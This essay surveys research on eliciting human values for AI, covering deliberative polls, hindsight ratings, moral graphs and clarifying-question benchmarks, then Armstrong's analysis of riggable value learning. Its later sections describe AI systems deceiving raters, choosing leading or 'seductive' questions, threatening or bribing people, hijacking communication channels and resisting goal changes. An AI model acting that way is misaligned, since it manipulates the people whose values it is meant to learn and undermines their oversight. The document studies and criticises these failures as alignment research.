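Another commenter questioned the rule that only swapping the two sets reverses the sign of *J*. Let *S*<sub>A</sub> be "I eat an apple" and *S*<sub>O</sub> be "I eat an orange". If someone prefers the apple today and the orange tomorrow, *J*(*S*<sub>A</sub>, *S*<sub>O</sub>) is positive today and negative tomorrow, which seems to break the rule.

The reversal doesn't strictly break the rule, because *f* assigns a separate judgement to each prompt, and each judgement obeys the rule by itself. The harder problem is what the AI should conclude about her taste in fruit. Armstrong regards the reversal as a conditional preference, which depends on circumstances. She might want whichever fruit she didn't eat yesterday. The commenter accepted that this was a sensible improvement but wasn't reassured, because if people can so easily overlook a relevant condition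 when choosing between an apple and an orange, they may overlook others in choices that matter more. The commenter also doubted that the mind contains preferences, as opposed to patterns of action that people describe as preferences.

Conditions are also easy to invent. After watching her choose fruit for a few days, the AI could find something else that changed whenever she changed her mind, such as the weather or the colour of her shirt. So it should test a proposed condition on new choices. If her choice depends on which fruit she had the day before, the AI should be able to predict what she will want next. If she were choosing at random, it would get ten predictions in a row right only about once in 1,000 attempts.

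She might still reject a condition that passes this test. The AI might find that she wants whichever fruit she saw advertised that morning, and use this to predict her choices perfectly. She may be happy to keep choosing fruit that way, but she probably wouldn't want the AI to choose her doctor that way.

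## Ways of asking that have been tried, and what they changed

A one-step hypothetical records a person's first reaction. Several groups of researchers have instead given people more information, more time or a look at the consequences before recording an answer. Nobody can observe a person's idealised preference, so the researchers measure things that should accompany a good answer, such as whether the person gives it however the question is worded, still endorses it after reflection, or is satisfied after seeing what it led to.

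### A weekend of discussion

A deliberative poll asks people for their opinions, gives them information and time to discuss the issue, then asks the same questions again. The political scientist James Fishkin invented the method to find out what the public would think about an issue if people could consider it properly. This is nearly a definition of an idealised preference, except that real people do the reflecting and have only a weekend to do it.

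*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Before they came, the voters rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They received briefing materials that experts with opposing views had checked, discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. The groups took no votes. On the last day, each person rated the proposals again in a confidential questionnaire. A control group of 844 voters filled in both questionnaires but didn't attend.

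Some opinions changed a great deal, while those of the control group hardly changed. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Republican support for DACA, which protects people brought into the country illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%.

Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only the briefing materials changed their opinions little or not at all. If that is typical, an AI that just tells someone the relevant facts and asks again will miss most of the change that reflection would make to her answer. Full-information theories of a person's good may have the same gap, unless "fully informed" includes having argued with people who disagree.

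It isn't clear what the discussion added, though. People may have heard arguments that the materials left out, or met someone a policy would affect. They may also have wanted to get on with the dozen people they were spending the weekend with. Only the first two seem like good reasons to change one's mind. A confidential questionnaire reduces the pressure to conform but doesn't remove it, since friends' opinions can influence people in private too.

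*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed the same voters for about a year. It combined their answers on the 26 most polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Average score | Before the weekend | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
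| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |

The voters moved left on four subjects and right on the economy, which is some evidence that the organisers hadn't just pushed everyone in one direction. Ten months later, most of the change had gone. Health care looks like an exception, but when the researchers compared the participants with the control group, all the long-term effects on policy views seemed to disappear.

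Fishkin and colleagues don't think this undermines the method. They want to learn what people think when they have just heard both sides and the issues are fresh in their minds. Afterwards, people forget the arguments and go back to their usual friends and news sources. That is a reasonable defence of deliberative polls as advice to a government, which can act on Sunday's answers. An AI that acts for one person over many years has a harder problem. Suppose a woman opposed DACA before the weekend, supported it on the Sunday, and opposed it again the following July. The AI can't tell from these answers alone whether she has forgotten why she changed her mind or was carried along by a friendly group that weekend. If she has forgotten, it should probably go by what she said on the Sunday. If she was carried along, it should go by what she said in July.

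The AI could remind her in July of the reasons she gave in September and ask which answer she stands by. The Sunday answer regains some authority if she says she had forgotten about the people who grew up in the country, but not if she remembers them and no longer finds the argument convincing.

The weekend may have had a more lasting effect on how people took part in politics. A year later, participants still differed from the control group in their voting intentions and actual voting, which the follow-up study attributes to greater political engagement. Fishkin is the lead author of both studies, and Democracy Journal describes deliberative polling as more or less owned and operated by him, so independent tests would be useful. The use of a control group and the publication of the reversal count in the studies' favour.

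### Showing the outcome before asking for a rating

People usually rate a chatbot's advice before they know how it turned out, so their rating depends on their expectations, which the chatbot has just influenced. A shopping assistant that falsely claims a television has 8K resolution can get an excellent rating if the customer rates it before the television arrives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models on people's judgements, can reward this kind of deception.

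*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters the outcome of a piece of advice before they rate it. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a second model simulates what the user would do and what would happen to her.

Let *U* be the value of what happens to the user, *b* her beliefs after talking to the chatbot, and *w* the second model's beliefs about the world. An immediate rating reflects E[*U* | *b*], the value she expects given what she now believes. A rating in hindsight reflects E[*U* | *w*]. The chatbot can change *b* by exaggerating how good the television is, but it can't change *w* if the second model works out what the television is like without seeing the conversation. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. The second model will sometimes be wrong, but its errors give the chatbot no reason to lie as long as they don't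 depend on what the chatbot said.

Liang and colleagues first trained small language models with another model simulating the users. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but worsened the users' actual results, until on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight ratings improved both.

They then recruited 200 people online to test two of the finished chatbots. Each participant saw a list of products with some features hidden, received a requirement such as 8K resolution, and questioned one of the chatbots before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, then rated it again after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return what they had bought. The researchers also calculated a "true utility", which was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement.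 For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the second chatbot. This is good evidence that the timing of a question can matter more than its wording.

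But the researchers gave each participant a requirement, so the participants didn't have to work out what they wanted. The experiment shows that people rate a chatbot lower once they learn it misled them about a fact. It doesn't test whether a second rating would reveal that someone had wanted the wrong thing.

Even in the shop, satisfaction in hindsight can be high after a poor choice. Suppose two televisions have 8K resolution, one for $300 and one for $900, and a woman buys the expensive one. Her true utility is only one third. But if she later learns only that her television does have 8K resolution, she has no reason to complain.

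People who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating. If a chatbot wrongly told one of them that no television met her requirement, she could remain satisfied with its help. This is a milder version of the case in which the AI spares Fred disappointment by making sure he never opens his box. *RLHS* also describes a fuller version of hindsight, which gives the rater all the relevant information. That would solve the problem in both examples, but it requires a complete list of what the rater could have had.

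Choices such as whether a woman should take a job in another city raise further problems. Someone has to describe the simulated outcome to her, and "you see your mother twice a year" may produce a different reaction from "you fly home every summer and Christmas". If the AI waits for the real outcome, the move may have partly caused her satisfaction. Having chosen the job may make her value it more, and five years in a competitive office may make her care more about prestige. She could be sincerely glad that she moved, but she might have been equally glad if she had stayed.

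### Asking which value is wiser

Fishkin's method and the hindsight method collect better-considered opinions about policies or services. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman instead ask people for the values behind their opinions, then ask which of two values is wiser. They call the result a moral graph.

The process starts with an interview by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The participant considers how a chatbot should answer a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. Some participants start with a slogan like "Abortion is murder", and GPT-4 then asks what they would pay attention to when advising her, or what good thing their rule protects. If they can't say, it can ask about a time they acted on that value, or about someone they admire for it.

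The interview ends with a "values card", a short list of what to pay attention to, which the participant can edit. One participant wanted the chatbot to help the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues include a consideration only if people care about it for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs one that is open, which isn't a value, but her wish for a place where they can talk intimately might be one.

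GPT-4 changes how it asks when one approach fails, which makes this one of the few systems that choose between forms of question. But it stops once it can write a card with confidence, without finding out which form best brought out the person's values or asking her which she would prefer.

Next, GPT-4 writes short stories in which someone moves from one value to another. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one. In one part of the graph, people judged that it was wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of diverse viewpoints.

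A sample of 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, spent a median of 15 minutes on the exercise and produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 97% ended up with a card. Even though the exercise included abortion, 89.1% felt well represented by the process afterwards, and 89% thought their own value had a fair position in the graph.

It is less clear what people were endorsing. A woman who thinks abortion is murder may sincerely want the girl to talk to someone wise, and she may recognise herself in a card that mentions only this. But she may also want the girl not to have an abortion, which the card leaves out. Klingefjord and colleagues would say that the slogan hid what she really valued, and that conflicts between slogans are often illusory. They must sometimes be right, but in other cases the interview may have produced agreement by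 leaving out what people disagree about. She can feel well represented by the card and still be unhappy with how a chatbot uses it.

Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether the cards apply to new situations. Participants selected a card as wise for their scenario 38.2% of the time when it was written for that scenario, and 38.3% of the time when it was written for a different one. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise, but we would also expect the same result if the cards were too vague to belong to any particular scenario.

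The judgements of wisdom have a more serious problem. GPT-4 has instructions to make each change of value look like a plausible gain, so a "yes" may mean only that the story was convincing. Schuman and Presser's check of asking comparable people about the reverse statement would work here too. Suppose 70% of one group think a character became wiser by moving from value A to value B, and 60% of a comparable group think another character became wiser by moving from B to A. Then at least 30% of people would approve of whichever story they read.

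The graph contained only one small loop, in which the arrows led back to where they started. People who approved of everything should produce many loops, so this is some evidence that participants didn't. But GPT-4 also chose which values to compare, so some of the graph's consistency may come from GPT-4. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the result, and suggest replacing the stories with real changes of mind from people's conversations.

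To find the wisest values, the researchers use PageRank, an algorithm that search engines have used to rank web pages by their links. If people judge value A wiser than value B, and value C wiser than A, the votes for A over B also count indirectly towards C. One value, called "Informed Autonomy", was the most common among participants who had had or considered an abortion. It rose towards the top of this ranking as more votes came in, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The researchers hope this means that the method can find expertise without anyone appointing experts. But this is only one example, and people who disagree about abortion may also disagree about whether having had or considered one makes someone an expert.

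The indirect votes assume that approval carries over from one step to the next, which Armstrong's imagined chain of improvements gives us reason to doubt. Klingefjord and colleagues think their results support the assumption for at least one step, but say it needs more research. Still, the arrows have an advantage over Yudkowsky's extrapolation because people can inspect each one and object to it. The researchers hadn't finished training a chatbot on a moral graph when they published the study, so they didn't yet know whether doing so would produce a better one.

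### When a question is worth asking

Most people wouldn't want a 15-minute interview before an AI writes an email. *When to Ask a Question*, by Park, Donahue and Raghavan, models an AI that has to decide how many questions to ask before it writes the email or plans a holiday.

The task involves *n* yes-or-no preferences. People belong to one of two groups with opposite typical tastes, and each person departs from her group's taste on any given point with probability *p*. The AI asks about *k* of the preferences, guesses the rest, and gets *B* of them wrong. Her utility is

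*U* = *n* − *k* − *B*,

so answering a question costs her as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose a holiday involves ten such choices, the groups are of equal size, and *p* is 0.1. If the AI asks nothing, it gets half the choices wrong on average and her utility is 5. If it asks about one choice and assumes the other nine follow the same pattern, each guess is right with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. It gets 1.62 wrong on average, and her utility is 10 − 1 − 1.62 = 7.38. If *p* is 0.4, each guess is right only 52% of the time and her utility is 4.68, so the AI shouldn't ask. A question is useful here mainly because its answer is a clue to her other preferences.

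Now let 90% of people belong to one group, with *p* at 0.1 again. An AI that asks nothing will plan every holiday for the larger group. If it asks one question and follows the answer, both groups do equally well.

| Average utility | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| One question | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

An AI that maximises average utility won't ask, so people in the smaller group will get holidays that don't suit them. Park and colleagues show that giving more weight to the worst-off can justify more questions. In their model, though, increasing that weight eventually justifies fewer. An AI that cares only about the worst case gains nothing by asking, because however many questions it asks, some very unusual person will disagree with all its remaining guesses.

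They also tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as the kinds that person liked. They set the penalty for asking a question at 0.3 times the penalty for a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility, but as they gave more weight to equality, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. How much to ask therefore depends partly on a value judgement that the designers make before the AI asks any questions.

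The model assumes that people know what they want and that their answers are correct. If her answer in the first holiday example is only 80% reliable, the utility from asking one question falls from 7.38 to about 6. The drop is this large because the AI uses her answer to guess nine other preferences. If the answer is less than about 65% reliable, the AI shouldn't ask.

Wording could therefore matter a lot. Park and colleagues suspect, for example, that people may not respond well to "Is this a polite email or not?" but could say whether the email should begin with a salutation. The second question is easier, but its answer is useful only if people who want salutations also tend to want polite emails. The model counts questions and cannot represent this trade-off.

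### Missing details and unsettled values

An AI also has to notice that it needs to ask. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 language models did so. For the part on clarifying questions, GPT-4.1 wrote 500 requests that each lacked some crucial information. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for faults such as asking only generic questions.

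The models averaged 12.8% of the available marks, and 12 of the 20 got less than 10%. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored far higher than the others, at 66.9%, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit. The way the user wrote therefore affected this model's tendency to ask, much as an AI's phrasing affects people's answers.

Developers have released many newer models since, so these scores mainly show how assistants behaved up to 2025. A low score isn't always bad for the user. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that an experienced user may know her request is ambiguous and prefer a complete answer based on reasonable guesses. The marking is also uncertain. When 468 people judged a sample of replies from the whole benchmark, o3's agreement with their average was 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.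 An individual's agreement with the others' average was only 0.32, so people often disagreed about what a good reply was.

These tests cover missing details, so an AI that does well on them may still be bad at asking about values. Suppose someone asks for a dinner recipe without mentioning that one of her guests is allergic to nuts. She knows about the allergy, almost any clear question will get her to mention it, and she can check the recipe herself. If she asks whether to move away from her mother for a better job, the missing information is how much she cares about the job and about being near her mother. She may not know, and the AI's question may influence what she decides.

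A question about a detail can also turn into a question about values. "How long should the email be?" is easy to answer if the user is writing to a plumber. If she is writing to a sister she hasn't spoken to for three years, the answer may depend on whether she wants to make up with her. The AI could look for signs of this, such as a long hesitation, a different answer when it rephrases the question, or the reply "what do you think?" Asking for a word count would then hide the real choice, and it might be better to ask what she hopes will happen after her sister reads the email.

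### Wrong answers that pass the tests

Even if an AI tries to avoid all these difficulties by relying only on answers that stay the same in every wording, it can still be misled by a mistake that the person brings to every question. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, will ask for milk whether the AI offers him milk or water, offers him water or milk, or asks what he would like to drink.

The AI can also get stable answers by asking questions that are too vague to be useful. Klingefjord and colleagues criticize an earlier exercise for this problem. The exercise collected principles for AI from the public and selected those with broad support, including "The AI should always do the right thing". Most people would probably agree with that in any wording, before and after reflection, but the AI would learn nothing from it about what to do.

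Using several tests together helps because they often fail in different cases. The customers of the dishonest chatbot were satisfied at first but not after they learned the facts. A person whose answer depends on the order in which the AI asks two questions may be satisfied with either outcome, so hindsight alone wouldn't reveal the effect of the order. Someone may endorse a values card but object when she sees the advice a chatbot bases on it.

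Some errors can't be detected from a person's answers. Suppose a woman wants an 8K television and the chatbot wrongly tells her that the shop doesn't have one. However it asks, she will say she doesn't want to buy anything, even after thinking about it overnight, and she may still be satisfied a month later. Liang and colleagues could detect this error because they had a table of every television's features. No such table exists for how much she should care about her job and her mother, so the AI can check her answers about those only against other things she says and does, some of which its own questions may have influenced.

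## Questions chosen for the answer they produce

An AI can distort people's answers by accident, as pollsters do when the order of two questions affects the replies, but it can also have a reason to distort them. If an AI will act on whatever values it learns, it does better by its own measure when those values are easy to satisfy. Once it can predict which wording will get which answer, it can choose the wording that leads people to express values that are easier to satisfy.

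### Cake or death

In Armstrong's usual example, named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, an AI doesn't know whether people value cake or death. If it asks a dull question, they say "cake", but it could ask a question so seductive that they would say "death".

Suppose an AI is built to assume that people are rational and to look for values that explain everything they say. A plain preference for cake or for death can't explain both answers, but a preference that depends on the question can. The AI could therefore settle on that explanation instead of the obvious one, that the seductive question misleads people.

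| | After the dull question | After the seductive question |
|---|---|---|
| Value of cake | 1 | 0 |
| Value of death | 0 | 1 |

These values fit all the answers and correctly predict future ones, so more questions of either kind will only confirm them. But the AI decides which question to ask. If killing people is easier than baking for them, it will ask the seductive question and then kill them.

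Armstrong argues against having the AI exclude its own questions from the things people might care about, even though it asks them to gather evidence. Once asked, a question is a vibration in the air, and so as much a part of the world as a cake. People's preferences also often depend on what someone has said. For example, a woman may want to go to a party only if the host invited her. If designers forbade the AI to take words into account at all, it would ignore the invitation.

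Armstrong also gives a cruder example, in which someone threatens people with a gun and tells them to say they are perfectly happy, so they say it. A sensible model of people implies that they are lying, but a model in which people are perfectly rational implies that they like being threatened.

### What the learner stands to gain

Suppose an AI thinks a woman is equally likely to value cake or death. Providing death is worth 10 if she values death, providing cake is worth 3 if she values cake, and providing the one she doesn't value is worth nothing. Whatever she values, she will say "death" to the seductive question and "cake" to the dull one.

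An AI that adopts any answer it hears expects a value of 10 from the seductive question, because it will then be certain that she values death, and it will provide it. It expects only 3 from the dull question. If it asks nothing, it will choose death anyway, for an expected value of 5. So it will ask the seductive question, and it would rather ask nothing than the dull one.

An AI that knows the wording determines her answer learns nothing from either question. It stays at 50/50 and expects 5 whichever it asks, so it has no reason to prefer the seductive question. It is still unsafe, though. It will choose death because a half chance of 10 is worth more than a half chance of 3.

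The AI does have a reason to look for a better question, though. Suppose there is also a plain question that she always answers correctly, and a slanted one that always gets "death" if she values death and gets it 60% of the time if she values cake. The plain question is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5. The slanted question gets "death" 80% of the time overall. An AI that accounts for the slant will be only 62.5% sure that she values death after hearing "death", but certain that she values cake after hearing "cake". The slanted question is therefore worth 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.6.

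| What the AI asks | Expected value if it adopts any answer | Expected value if it allows for the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Seductive question | 10 | 5 |
| Slanted question | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Plain question | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Dull question | 3 | 5 |

The credulous AI prefers questions that more strongly favour "death". The other AI prefers questions whose answers depend more on what she values, so it has a motive to ask well without being told to. But its calculation relies on the 60% figure. If it believed the slanted question was as reliable as the plain one, it would have no motive to prefer either and might mislead itself by chance.

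### Whether anyone would build the credulous learner

A commenter who had read Armstrong's work doubted that a sensibly designed AI would behave this way. An AI that doesn't know its wording affects her answer won't choose the wording for that effect, and one that does know will discount the answer. The commenter couldn't construct a Bayesian agent (one that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability) that would both exploit the effect and believe the result. Manipulation could arise if the designers directly specified how the AI should change its beliefs after each answer, instead of giving it a model of how people come to say things, or if the model allowed the AI's actions to change the values it was trying to learn. The commenter thought designers would be unlikely to do either.

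Armstrong replied that he hadn't seen a decent Bayesian approach. He thought most proposed methods for value learning let the AI's actions affect the values it would learn, probably including methods based on people's approval. He also pointed out that an AI can follow the rules of probability perfectly while assuming that people are rational. Such an AI would still ask the seductive question, but would treat it as a way of satisfying people rather than changing their minds.

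The commenter is right that an accurate model of her answers removes the incentive, as the right-hand column shows. But the credulous learner isn't a strange design. Training a chatbot on immediate ratings comes close to telling it to adopt whatever people say, and the shopping chatbots in the study by Liang and colleagues learned to please customers while leaving them worse off. The developers used the ratings as the target and didn't have to specify a foolish rule for interpreting answers.

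### Choosing when, whom and whether to ask

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an AI with a good model of people could get the answers it wanted. It could put certain questions to certain people, or wait until someone was particularly tired or alert. It could use deliberately ambiguous language, or a word that it understands differently from the person. It could also ask leading questions or invent hypothetical cases that tend to get a particular response.

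In the trolley problem, pulling a lever to divert the trolley towards someone is formally quite similar to pushing someone in front of it, but people tend to react differently to the two cases. An AI that learns general rules from simple examples could ask a person an ordinary question about the lever alone, conclude from her honest answer that she wants to minimise deaths, and then apply this rule to a case that is more like pushing.

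In more extreme cases, which would be easier to recognise as wrong, the AI could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers. Honest interviewers also choose whom to ask, pick a convenient time and use hypothetical cases, so using these methods doesn't by itself prove that an AI is seeking a particular answer.

An AI can also avoid an unwelcome answer by not asking. In Armstrong's version, an AI divided evenly between valuing cake and valuing death can bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it judges its future actions by its present, divided values, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking leads to each outcome half the time, for an average of 1, while not asking leads to three deaths for certain, so the AI doesn't ask. The designers can fix this by having it judge each outcome by the values it will hold at the time. Asking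 is then worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, more than the 1.5 from not asking, so the AI asks.

That repair fails if the AI can already predict that she will say "cake". Asking would then commit it to one cake, worth 1, but its values stay divided until it asks, so three deaths are still worth 1.5. Armstrong compares this to plausible deniability. The fault is that the AI can predict her answer but doesn't update its values until it hears it.

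### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and three researchers at DeepMind later generalized the problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020). Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal, so pursuing it yields a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine. Choosing which parent to ask is like choosing between two wordings of the same question.

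If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing a career. This learning process is riggable, meaning that the learner's choice of actions can shift what it will conclude on average. But if the parents always agree and the child doesn't know which career they favor, asking either one only reveals an answer that is already settled. The process is then uninfluenceable, because the conclusion depends only on facts that the learner can't change.

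In an intermediate case, the parents decide independently, and each is equally likely to name either career. The chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't change the probability and the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still determines the career, though the child doesn't know which parent will give which answer.

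In the formal definitions, *h* is the complete history of what the AI did and observed, and a learning process gives every reward function *R* a probability, P(*R* | *h*). Each history therefore leads to an average reward function,

*e*(*h*) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> P(*R* | *h*) *R*.

The process is unriggable if, from any point in the interaction, the expected value of *e*(*h*) is the same whatever the AI goes on to do. It is uninfluenceable if some rule P(*R* | μ) gives the probabilities of reward functions from the environment μ alone, so that

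P(*R* | *h*) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> P(*R* | μ) P(μ | *h*).

Here μ includes how each parent would answer. The AI's actions can show it which environment it is in, but they can't affect which reward function is right in that environment.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An unriggable process may still be influenceable, but it has the same averages as some uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough. A chess example shows why the difference matters. A coin decides whether an AI plays white or black, and the AI normally wants its own side to win. Before the coin lands, the AI can arrange to want the other side to win. Whether or not it switches, there is a 50% chance that it will want white to win, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will switch, because losing at chess deliberately is much easier than winning.

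Riggable learners can also choose an action that is worse under every reward function they might end up with. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career the child adopts. A child who knows what each parent will say still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Yet with either career held fixed, banker or doctor, the reward would have been 1 higher if the child had asked the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable learner never makes such a sacrifice, and that any riggable learner would make one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

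The researchers tested the career example on a small grid, where a simulated robot could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The standard robot took its goal from whichever parent it reached first and remained evenly divided between the two careers if it reached neither. A second robot pursued whatever the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her. The researchers treated her answer as correct for both robots.

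| What the robot knew about the parents' answers | Standard robot's own estimate | Standard robot, by the mother's answer | Second robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, either career equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same, either career equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard robot walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. When it knew both parents would say "doctor", it avoided them and took the money. When it didn't know what they would say, it asked the father because he was nearer, though he might disagree with the mother. These results follow almost directly from the setup, so they illustrate the theory well but don't show how often real systems behave this way.

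A learning process can be uninfluenceable and still be bad. The odd preference for cake after a dull question and death after a seductive one depends only on how people would respond to each question, which the AI can't change. An AI that learned this preference would meet the definition of uninfluenceable, and would still ask the seductive question and start killing. Armstrong and colleagues say they are assessing whether the learning process is bad, not whether the agent's behaviour is. Their conditions can therefore stop an AI from choosing its conclusion without ensuring that the conclusion is right.

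### Removing the incentive

An AI can't rig an answer that already exists. If designers tell it to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can only try to find out what was written, whereas if the reward will be written an hour from now, the AI can write it itself. Armstrong's suggestion that an AI should learn from a person's behaviour over the past year prevents rigging in the same way, because the AI can't change past behaviour. But that behaviour may reveal little about how the person would answer a question they have never faced, and someone else's choice of wording may have shaped the answers they have already given.

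*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes another option called direct learning, where the agent tries to optimise the reward function its user intended and treats what she says as evidence about it. The agent can't tamper with this function, because it is defined as whatever the user intended. But the designers must still supply a model of how her words relate to her intentions, and Armstrong and the commenter disagreed largely about whether anyone can supply one.

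Counterfactual questions let the AI use future answers safely. The designers could tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written in the envelope if the AI had never been switched on. The AI could still put its own message inside, but it would learn nothing from this about what the person would have written. Armstrong and colleagues show how to convert any learning process into a counterfactual one. The designers pick a default policy, and the correct reward function becomes the one that the process would have reached if the AI had followed that policy, as with the second robot.

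For cake and death, the default might be to ask the dull question. The AI could say anything to people, but its goal would depend on how they would have answered that question. Someone still has to choose the default wording. In the 1950 survey about journalists, the default question order would determine whether most Americans seemed to support admitting communist journalists. The designers can bias the result as easily as the AI can, though they may have less to gain from an easy goal. The AI also has to estimate how people would have answered without its influence, which gets harder the more it has talked to them.

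Conservation of expected evidence is a rule of probability that limits what an agent can expect to learn. The average of its possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must equal its present belief. The AI that allowed for the slanted question obeyed this rule, since an 80% chance of being 62.5% sure averages out to its original 50%. Armstrong proposes the same rule for values and calls it conservation of expected ethics. If *C*(*u*) means that *u* is the correct utility function, then for every action *a*,

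E[P(*C*(*u*) | *a*)] = P(*C*(*u*)).

A commenter argued that such a rule makes it fairly simple to stop an AI from planning manipulative questions. Suppose the AI wonders whether people would like it to lobotomise and drug them into permanent bliss. If it thinks this very unlikely, the question isn't worth asking. If it is unsure, people should want it to ask, and under the rule it can't expect any sequence of questions to move its opinion one way on average. The commenter accepted that the rule doesn't help if the AI starts out confident that people want lobotomies, because then it won't ask.

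The rule also doesn't guarantee that the AI learns anything true. Suppose the credulous AI asks the woman about cake and death in such a confusing way that she answers at random. Her answers are evenly split, so its average belief stays at 50%, and it expects 6.5, as it would from the plain question. But its choice matches what she values only half the time, so the true expected value is 3.25, less than the 5 it would have got by not asking.

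Armstrong found another gap. Suppose the AI can make three of whichever is easier, cakes or deaths, but only one of the other, and doesn't yet know which is easier. It expects to make three of the easier one and to be right half the time, for a value of 1.5. If a reliable source then tells it that the right value is the harder one, it can expect only 1, so it would rather not hear this. Yet the news is equally likely to favour cake or death, so it doesn't break the rule. Armstrong therefore strengthens the rule to cover every fact *h* that the AI might learn:

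E[P(*C*(*u*) | *h*, *a*)] = P(*C*(*u*) | *h*).

He says it isn't clear how to build an AI that satisfies this version, and that it might be too strong to be useful.

He also offers a more practical design that compensates the AI when its goal is changed. Suppose it is pursuing death, with an expected utility of 10, and its operators are about to switch it to pursuing cake, with an expected utility of 3. The design adds 7 to its utility when they make the switch, so it expects 10 either way and has no reason to resist the change or bring it about. But it also has no reason to ask what people value, unless the designers add one, which would upset the balance. And because the compensation makes up for any loss, the AI would burn down every bakery today to cause one more death before the switch.

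Designers could instead ban particular tactics, such as threats, flattery or questioning people when they are tired. Armstrong thinks this may work for an AI of limited ability, particularly if its values are already close to people's, because it will then have less to gain by manipulating them. But the AI still has an incentive to manipulate. If 30 of 100 possible wordings would get the answer "death" and the designers ban the ten worst, the AI can use one of the other 20.

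All these remedies fit badly with letting people correct the AI as it learns. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Asking someone which wording to use, and then using it, lets her modify the process in this way. An AI that can get her to say "death" with a seductive question may also be able to get her to say that the seductive question is the better one. So meta-questions don't remove the incentive by themselves, and they need the same protection as any other question.

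### Manipulation and explanation

Telling the AI not to manipulate people would be simpler, if designers could specify what that means. Armstrong once thought they probably could, but came to doubt it. He argues that almost any AI that cares what people do has some reason to influence them. A friendly AI will also care about their states of mind, because it should want them to be happy. So designers can't rely on the AI having no motive to influence people.

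It is then hard to tell manipulation from explanation. Someone explaining a complicated subject to a person who knows less will simplify it, leave things out, stress what helps and play down what would confuse. A clever manipulator does the same. Requiring the AI to tell the truth isn't enough, since it can mislead people by selecting which true facts to tell them. Even if it has to tell them every relevant fact, it can still mislead them through the order it chooses.

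Armstrong suggests that the only difference may be whether people end up understanding the situation better. He sees two problems with using this as the test. Understanding is hard to measure, and an AI rewarded for producing understanding is aiming at a particular state of mind, which is what the designers were trying to prevent.

One reply to Armstrong gives an example where someone's understanding improves but their choice gets worse. Suppose a woman choosing between two slot machines thinks that machine A pays 1 per play on average and machine B pays 2. In fact, A pays 1/2 and B pays 2/3, so she is too optimistic about both but rightly prefers B. An AI then shows her a long, accurate record of B's payouts. She now knows that B pays 2/3 but still believes that A pays 1, so she switches to A, which actually pays 1/6 less per play on average.

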